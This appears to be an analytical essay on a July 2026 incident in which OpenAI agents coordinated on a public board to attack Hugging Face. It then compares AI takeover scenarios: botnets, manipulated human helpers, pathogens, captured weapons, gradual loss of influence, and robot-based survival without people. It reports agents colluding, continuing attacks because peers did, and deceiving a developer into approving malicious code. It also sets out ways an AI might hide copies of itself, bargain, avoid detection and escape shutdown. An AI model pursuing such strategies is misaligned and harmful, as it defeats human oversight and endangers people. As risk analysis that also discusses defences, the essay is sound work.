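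The agents' similarity probably helped too. METR noticed that agents immediately understood messages that seemed too short to make sense, and suggests that they shared a lot of context because their models and tasks were the same or similar.

A group's behaviour depends on how its agents are connected as well as on the agents themselves. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) cites experiments in which populations of language models developed common conventions without instructions. It points out that a network can shape a population's behaviour by determining what information each agent sees. On one board in July, every participant could find the requests, results and assignments. Moltbook is also public, but its agents mostly left a single reply and moved on.

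Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, and the models were different, so we can't tell which mattered most. The two investigations also selected their evidence differently. Li and colleagues counted every post they made, including those that nobody answered, while METR studied agents that had already found the board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If that means at least 20,000, no more than 6% joined the board, and the great majority of the July agents took no part in the collective either.

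### One actor, many, or something between

OpenAI calls the July group an "agent collective", but commentators disagree about how seriously to take such terms. Rao's *Walter Mitty Effects in AI Incident* describes two extreme views, one that the incident was an early outbreak of machine civilisation and the other that it was an ordinary security failure caused by poor isolation and an irresponsible test. The second view explains how the agents could reach one another and Hugging Face, but not why they then divided up the work.

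Newport (2026), in *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?*, argues that an "agent swarm" is really a strategy for managing prompts, in which one program splits a job into steps and sends them to others. This describes popular coding tools well. Newport later added a note that the description could mislead readers about the Hugging Face attack. In that attack, OpenAI had started the agents separately, and no program above them had divided up the job.

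The definition from Jørgensen and colleagues can make the dispute more precise. If the group was one agent, we should be able to predict how it responded to changes from a single goal, and often we can. When one agent found a promising way into Hugging Face, hundreds of others left their projects within hours. When the founder's budget ran low, a successor continued its work.

However, the agents' individual goals could also explain much of this behaviour. METR had its AI analysts classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. Ninety-seven showed an interest in the scoring system, which each could have wanted to understand for its own task. Only 25 had an assignment or a role in a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or the collective. METR didn't check these classifications carefully, but they suggest that the attack depended more on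 similar agents reaching similar conclusions than on orders.

The sacrifices are harder to explain by individual goals. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to volunteer for an experiment that could benefit only others. Many volunteers were giving up very little because they believed they had already lost their chance of passing, but that would only have made them indifferent and doesn't explain why they chose to help.

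A stronger test would be to remove the coordinators and see whether the rest kept pursuing the same aim. Something similar happened on 12 July, but so many ordinary members stopped at the same time that the fall in activity is weak evidence of how much the coordinators mattered.

The group may also have become more unified over time. *When Models Identify as a Swarm* suggests that an agent partly infers what it is from how others treat it. An agent that sees itself as a member of a swarm writes messages that encourage others to see themselves the same way, and those messages gradually fill the board. Latecomers joined the attack very quickly, as this theory predicts, but there was also more to join by the time they arrived, so their speed isn't strong evidence for it.

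Even a loose group of agents can behave in ways that tests of single agents would miss. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* warns that a group of individually safe agents is often not safe, and that many instances may fail together. It quotes an agent that reasoned it should continue an attack because "peers doing it".

The July group is probably best described as something between one actor and many. It resembled a volunteer software project, in which people bring their own problems, build things others can use, and follow coordinators they are free to ignore. For a few days, a single goal predicted much of what its members did, including some things that their own interests did not predict. But the group had no fixed membership, and no single agent directed it. It also didn't depend entirely on one message board, since the agents had used another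 one earlier and exchanged files elsewhere.

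## Takeover scenarios and what each needs from the physical world

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 didn't need bodies, because everything they were after was on a computer. But running a country requires physical work, such as guarding ministries, driving lorries and keeping the electricity on. An AI without a body could bring about a takeover only if people or existing machines did this work for it, and researchers disagree about how much of it they would do.

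### The claim that an internet connection is enough

*The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, treats the fear of robots as a misconception. According to the institute, a superhuman AI with the wrong goals would need only an internet connection, which it could use to outwit financial markets, out-invent researchers and manipulate political leaders.

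In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord describes steps an AI might take to seize control. It might first hide thousands of copies of itself on poorly protected computers, so that deleting the original would achieve little. It could then steal money and recruit people through payment, blackmail or persuasion. Ord points out that the most powerful dictators conquered by getting other people to act for them, not by their own physical strength.

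Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022) that AIs wouldn't have to be superintelligent to defeat humanity, by which he meant killing, enslaving or forcibly containing all of us. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, and he estimated that whoever trained the first human-level model could use the same processors to run several hundred million copies for a year. A hostile population of that size with human skills would be a problem for civilisation.

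Yudkowsky and Soares add examples in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, from the online supplement to their 2025 book. Crime bosses have run their organisations from prison. A language model unintentionally caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that didn't exist. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a model that tended to flatter people, many users demanded it back. Yudkowsky and Soares ask what an AI could achieve if it set out to win loyal supporters.

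Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) is the most detailed version of the argument by a head of an AI company. It asks the reader to imagine being a national security adviser when a country of 50 million people appears, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. These "geniuses in a datacenter" have no bodies, but they can do anything a remote worker could do on a computer, and they think 10 to 100 times as fast as humans.

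Amodei considers the lack of a body the best objection to his view that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could take over the world. He answers that it could seize existing machines such as self-driving cars, speed up robotics research or build a fleet of robots. It could also pay or manipulate large numbers of people. It might not need a physical presence of its own, since people already carry out many instructions from people they have never met.

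Amodei's argument is about what such a country could do if it chose to. He rejects the view that training will inevitably make AI seek power, but he thinks models are unpredictable enough for the danger to be real. People can take that danger seriously without believing that today's systems could take over, and the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that they couldn't cause humanity to lose control. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists what they would have to do much better, such as planning over long periods, hiding their actions and resisting shutdown. It also lists gaining access to real-world systems, but not having a body.

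The examples of human helpers show that AI can get some physical things done, but Amodei's scenario requires more. Unlike a crowd that goes home when a parade doesn't arrive, an army has to keep following orders after people start shooting at it.

### Power, permits and suspicious workers

The journalist Timothy B. Lee made the opposing case in 2023 in his newsletter, Understanding AI. He argued that intelligence helps anyone who wants to take over the world, but so do workers, infrastructure and natural resources, and a rogue AI would start out controlling none of these. Few if any robots could repair an overhead power line, drive a delivery truck or replace a failing server. An AI that killed the people who do these jobs would soon lose its electricity, and later its hardware.

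New hardware would be harder still to obtain. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and each machine contains about 100,000 parts. ASML's suppliers depend on other suppliers, who in turn rely on mines, roads and lorry drivers. A superintelligence might understand every step better than the people involved and still be unable to carry out any of them.

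In the discussion that followed his article, Lee answered Karnofsky's suggestion that AIs could develop enough military equipment to overpower civilisation. He imagined an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million remote workers. It would need large factories to build killer robots. In most of the developed world a large factory requires a permit, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive and learn what the building was for. The staff would work out what they were making, and some would tell the government.

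Lee also considered ways the AI could avoid attention. On a deserted Pacific island, it would have to build a port and an airport before it could start on the factories, and the United States would probably notice the deliveries. Many small secret workshops could accumulate rifles, but a global war would require larger weapons, which need larger plants. Each plan would take years, and Lee expected somebody to notice and stop the AI long before it became a global threat. He conceded that a superintelligence might think of something he couldn't.

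Several readers replied that people already take instructions from machines. A rogue AI in an Amazon warehouse could send goods anywhere, because the staff pack what the system tells them to pack. One in control of Google Maps could create traffic jams or keep voters away from polling stations. Lee liked these examples but couldn't see how anyone would get from traffic jams and toy drones to ruling the world.

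People often use the European conquest of the Americas as an analogy for the arrival of a superior intelligence. In another exchange, one reader objected that the Europeans weren't more intelligent than the people they conquered. They had brought cannons and muskets, which would have taken them decades to make without modern tools. The analogy therefore supports Lee more than his opponents, at least for an AI that arrives with no equipment.

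*Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario* tries to turn Karnofsky's argument into a story about particular countries in 2036 and makes a related complaint, that the argument leaves out the likely geopolitics and the general messiness of events. Hundreds of millions of AIs would presumably work for rival companies and governments, and each would have reasons to watch the others.

### Waiting, bargaining and asking for robots

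Lee's argument is strong against an AI that rebels early and in secret. An AI that planned well would have other options, and the simplest is to wait. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the longer AIs take to become clever enough, the more robots there will be for them to take over, and that companies may put AI in charge of whole fleets without any prompting. They also think software limits today's robots more than hardware does. If so, a capable enough AI could make existing robots much more useful overnight.

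An AI might also bargain for what it needs. If it could disable hospitals or payment systems, it might offer to leave them alone in return for more computing power. Or it might offer a government something valuable, such as better weapons than a rival has. Humans would supply the guards and engineers. But any such deal would reveal that an AI was bargaining for itself, and other governments would have good reason to destroy it.

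*AI 2027*, a scenario that former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, answers Lee most directly. In one of its two endings, the American and Chinese governments are racing each other and give their AIs special economic zones in which to build factories. The AIs don't have to deceive planning officers about what the factories are for, because the governments want as many robots as possible. They conceal only the robots' ultimate purpose. In 2030, once there are enough robots, the AIs kill nearly everyone with biological weapons and use drones against the survivors. In the other ending, the American developers slow down and people keep control of their AI.

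*AI 2027* is a story and can't show that this is likely, but it does show that Lee's objections depend on people opposing the build-up. Permits and suspicious workers don't protect against a programme that presidents support and that makes its workers rich.

When a reader raised a similar possibility, Lee replied that putting AI in charge of everything would be dangerous, so people should keep it away from weapons and other vital infrastructure. Lee and *AI 2027* therefore largely agree about the danger. Lee is more confident that people will see it in time, although he admits that they may lack the foresight and discipline.

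### Six scenarios compared

The words "takeover" and "catastrophe" cover events with very different physical requirements. The table separates six events that people often discuss together, though some could be stages of a single plan.

| Scenario | Physical means it needs | Who supplies them | Where people could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A swarm seizes computers | Processors, electricity and network links | Data centres and the owners of hijacked machines, mostly without knowing | Monitoring by model providers, security updates, cutting off computing power |
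| Fraud and persuasion | Human hands | People whom the AI pays, deceives, blackmails or wins over | Identity checks on payments, rules that need a second person's approval, a helper who talks |
| An engineered pathogen | A laboratory, materials and skilled work | Laboratory staff or companies that take orders | Screening of orders and customers, laboratory security, early detection of outbreaks |
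| Captured weapons | Missiles, drones or armed robots, and crews to maintain them | Armed forces | Separate networks, human approval before firing |
| Gradual loss of human influence | At first nothing new; later, machines that do most physical work | Companies and governments, voluntarily | Laws and elections, while people's work still gives them bargaining power |
| Extinction, with the AI surviving | Robots that can run power stations, mines, factories and repairs | People at first, then other robots | Any time before the robots can maintain and replace themselves |

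### A swarm that seizes computers

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei argues that the July agents did little damage because their abilities were limited, and that an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could have been catastrophic. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet" (a network of hijacked computers under common control) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

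The essay calls for the industry to slow down. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'* that Altman agreed within hours. Franzen also describes an earlier incident in which OpenAI agents communicated through a nearly abandoned German programmers' wiki, leaving about 18,000 posts. The agents needed no equipment of their own because they could use someone else's website.

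Security experts disagreed about the warning. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) quotes several who take it seriously, including one who pointed out that attackers would only have to compromise a few widely used software suppliers to have a global effect. Researchers at the security company Calif had already used AI to help build a worm that could take over WeChat accounts and spread to the owners' contacts without anyone clicking anything. Other experts noted that the internet is made up of many networks and technologies, so nobody could seize it all at once, and that the July agents had been running with some of their safeguards switched off.

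Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, raises the most useful objection, which is that AI agents' need for computing gives defenders a means of control they have never had over a botnet. An ordinary botnet costs its owner almost nothing because each hijacked device runs a tiny program. AI agents need a large model and the processors to run it. A company can watch agents that use its model and cut them off, and even if the agents use a model that anyone can download, somebody still has to pay for the computing.

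DeepSeek's V4-Pro shows how much a swarm currently depends on powerful hardware. The model is far too large to run on a hijacked laptop or home router. Such devices could carry out an attack, but the model directing them would need a few racks of expensive processors somewhere else. A swarm could try to pay for these with stolen money or hide among the other customers in a data centre. It would then depend on the data centre's owner not noticing, and a technician could stop that part of the swarm by unplugging it. Smaller models that perform as well would reduce this dependence.

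A persistent botnet could do enormous damage, but it would not by itself be a takeover. Governments and armies would still exist, and people could disconnect and rebuild machines, at great cost. To control a country, the swarm would have to use the computers to direct people or weapons.

### People as the means of acting

An AI that can earn or steal money can hire people, as Claudius did to fill its fridge. It can also try to deceive them. Down To Earth's *Cyber attacks?* describes a case from Britain's AI Security Institute in which an agent created fake identities and tried to manipulate a software developer into approving malicious code. The developer only had to click a button. Many steps in a larger plan would be just as small, and a person carrying one out may not know what it is for.

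The more people a plan requires, the harder it is to keep secret. Suppose each helper independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing something that exposes the plan. The chance of exposure is about 1% with ten helpers, 63% with 1,000, and over 99.9% with 10,000. The true figures are unknown, and helpers who don't understand the plan have less to reveal. Still, the growing risk of exposure makes it implausible that Lee's robot army could stay secret, and it is why smaller plans worry people more. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a superintelligence might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biological laboratory.

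A pathogen differs from the other scenarios because it would spread mostly without further help. The hard part comes earlier, when somebody has to do skilled laboratory work with real materials. An AI could give advice, but the laboratory and its suppliers would be separate from it, and people can check who is ordering materials and what they order. These checks matter just as much against human terrorists who use AI, whom many governments consider the more immediate danger.

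A pathogen gives an AI control over people only as part of a threat. If the AI released it, the victims would include the people who kept the power on. An AI that depended on human labour would therefore have a strong reason not to release one, if it cared about continuing to exist and correctly judged how much it depended on people.

### Captured weapons

An AI would need the fewest new helpers to use weapons that already have a computer in the firing process. But the armed forces still have to fuel, load and repair these weapons, so an AI that seized a drone base might be able to fly each drone only once. Armed drones also can't administer a country, so the AI could only use them to threaten the people who do.

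Nuclear weapons would give an AI its most powerful threat. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use them. An AI could still try to deceive those humans with false warnings of an attack. But launching the missiles wouldn't help an AI trying to rule, because a nuclear war would destroy the power grids and chip factories it would need.

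The American research organisation RAND has had officials and experts practise responding to a crisis in which an AI controls robots, drones and the systems that run water and power supplies. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants thought success would depend mostly on preparation. They wanted to have quick ways to analyse AI systems and cyberattacks, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed plan before the crisis began. Including infrastructure as well as robots in the exercise makes sense, because losing running water might make a city give in sooner than a few hundred hostile robots would.

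### Losing influence without an attack

People could also lose control without any AI breaking a law. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux asks what happens if we hand more and more of our decisions to machines, and how we would notice. He and the mathematician Alvin Moon have modelled how AI could gradually weaken people's ability to shape their own future.

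Amodei describes an economic version. He thinks democracy rests partly on the economy's need for most of the population, so ordinary people would lose leverage if AI removed that need. He mainly fears that a small group of very rich people would then control government policy. That would not be a takeover as defined here, because some humans would still be in charge. It could become one if those people also left their decisions to AI and could no longer regain control.

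This scenario needs no robots at first. A minister who always accepts an AI's advice has lost influence, even if human civil servants carry out the decisions. But if AI could do only office work, electricians, nurses and lorry drivers would still have a good deal of leverage, because they could go on strike. Robots matter later, because they would make such a strike useless. Companies might buy them to save labour, but doing so would remove one of the last peaceful ways to force a change.

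### How fast robots could multiply

In *AI 2027*, special economic zones make about a million robots a month in 2028, largely in converted factories. As support, it cites the car factories that switched to making aircraft and tanks in the Second World War. It also suggests that a fully robotic economy could double in size in less than a year, since a modern car factory already produces its own weight in cars in less time than that.

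*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, divides this growth into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, which Davidson and Hadshar think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots replace the workers, and robot factories build more robot factories. They estimate that this system could copy itself about once a year with today's physical technology and AI doing all the thinking. The third stage is nanotechnology, machines on a scale of millionths of a millimetre, which might eventually copy themselves in days or weeks.

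The system would also improve as it grew. Davidson and Hadshar think the number of robots would probably double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled. The table shows what this implies if the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles in steps. Ten doublings would multiply the number of robots about 1,000-fold, for example from a million to a billion.

| Doublings before the growth rate doubles | Time for ten doublings | Length of the tenth |
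|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 17 hours |
| 3 | 5.4 years | 6.5 weeks |
| 5 | 7.5 years | 6 months |
| Growth rate never changes | 10 years | 1 year |

The first row is hard to believe for machines of steel and copper, because nobody could mine the metal for half a billion robots in 17 hours. One reader of the essay raised a more general limit, which is that a solar-powered factory has to make the panels for its successor, and a panel needs months or longer to generate as much energy as its manufacture used. The scenarios in the other rows don't run into this problem as quickly, and even the last one would transform the world within a decade.

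AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* reaches a similar conclusion with input-output analysis, which traces how much each industry needs from the others. It also argues that AI would soon do mental work for a fraction of a human salary. That would reduce the cost of designing a factory more than it would shorten the time needed to build one.

The research organisation Epoch AI gives a more cautious estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026). The estimate assumes that robots suddenly become useful enough at the end of 2027 for demand to be almost unlimited. A new factory would take 6 to 9 months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries, although converting an American car plant might take only 6 to 10 months. The scarcest parts would be the precision gears in a robot's joints, and current world output would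 be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year.

Writing for Epoch, Denain and Rivière think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. Drones are easier to make, and 100 to 200 million a year looks achievable. *AI 2027* has a million robots being made each month, or 12 million a year. If most of them were humanoids, that would be above Epoch's plausible range, and about two years sooner.

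Part of the gap between the two estimates arises because Denain and Rivière leave out superintelligent managers and robots that build robots, both of which *AI 2027* relies on. American fighter plane production in the Second World War gives a rough idea of what urgency alone can achieve. It grew 2.8-fold a year during the mobilisation, up from 1.25-fold a year before it.

Both accounts begin with a lot of human labour. Denain and Rivière calculate that making ten million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's plant in Texas. Building the factories would take about 40,000 people, and running them would take another 40,000 to 120,000, not counting suppliers. Governments could hardly overlook such an effort, and they would have several years to decide what the robots should be able to do and who could give them orders.

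RAND has recommended that designers favour specialised robots over general ones, and that governments set security standards and ban combinations of abilities that are too dangerous. It found few restrictions that would not harm a country's competitiveness. One of Lee's readers suggested a simpler rule, that repair robots take orders only from a person on site, who might manage ten of them. Another replied that inspectors can't easily tell whether a robot has a wireless connection, but can see whether it has skilful hands. A ban on such hands would be easier to enforce but would make robots much less useful.

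### Gaining control and surviving without people

In a study published by RAND in 2025, a team of three led by Michael Vermeer examined whether AI could cause human extinction, leaving aside whether it would ever try. Vermeer summarises the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team started from the hypothesis that humans are too numerous, adaptable and widely spread for anyone to describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to refute it.

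Nuclear war didn't refute the hypothesis, because the team thinks some people would most likely survive the blasts, fallout and cold even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. Ordinary climate change didn't either, since people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and a few hundred million tonnes of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. That is less than the mass of plastic people make every year, but an AI would still need an industrial operation that international monitoring didn't detect.

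The team also considered pandemics a plausible threat. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. They concluded that a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, but the AI would still have to find the communities that had isolated themselves. According to the study, as quoted in The Sociable, a capable attacker might combine several methods, which would make extinction more likely than the separate analyses suggest.

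Vermeer lists four things an AI would have to do to succeed. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, and persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing. It would also have to keep operating after society collapsed, because killing the last survivors would take further action. The first three might be possible without robots. The fourth raises Lee's objection again, which applies however intelligent the AI is.

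Some of the AI's equipment could last for years without repairs. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 processors, faults in the processors or their memory caused roughly 200 interruptions in 54 days. If each interruption had destroyed a processor, a data centre without repairs would lose about 8% of its processors a year and still have half after eight years. The electricity would fail much sooner, because power stations need fuel and constant attention, and people have to repair power lines after storms. An AI with its own solar panels and batteries might keep a small site running for years, but it couldn't replace parts that wore out.

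Nobody knows how many robots an AI would need to do without people. Most human work serves human needs, such as food, health and schooling, which would no longer matter. If 1% of the world's roughly 3.6 billion workers were enough, and one robot could do one person's work, the AI would need 36 million robots. Factories could make that many in less than four years at ten million a year. The robots' lack of skill is a greater obstacle for now. They would have to repair power lines and one another, but even GPT-6 Astra couldn't insert a plug.

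Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that the RAND study largely ignores what happens if people lose control first. An AI that ruled a population could order some people to kill others or to build the weapons it lacked. Past genocides have needed only simple technology. An AI that could keep control would also have as long as it liked to finish. This is a good answer to anyone reassured by the difficulty of a sudden attack, but it assumes that the AI has already achieved lasting control, which is the hardest step to explain.

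Dependence on people is only partial protection. An AI that needs human electricians can't kill them all without harming itself, but it may still be able to rule them. Dictators depend on their subjects for food, taxes and soldiers, yet some have stayed in power for decades because people who consider refusing an order don't know whether others will refuse too. An AI that read everyone's messages could make this even harder to find out.

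The people who maintain an AI ruler's hardware could switch it off without fighting their way in, a weakness that a human dictator doesn't have. A few of them at the right sites might be enough. Copies elsewhere would reduce this danger, though each copy would need its own maintenance staff. The AI would therefore have good reason to order people to build robots that could do the maintenance, because the workers could then no longer threaten it by refusing to work.
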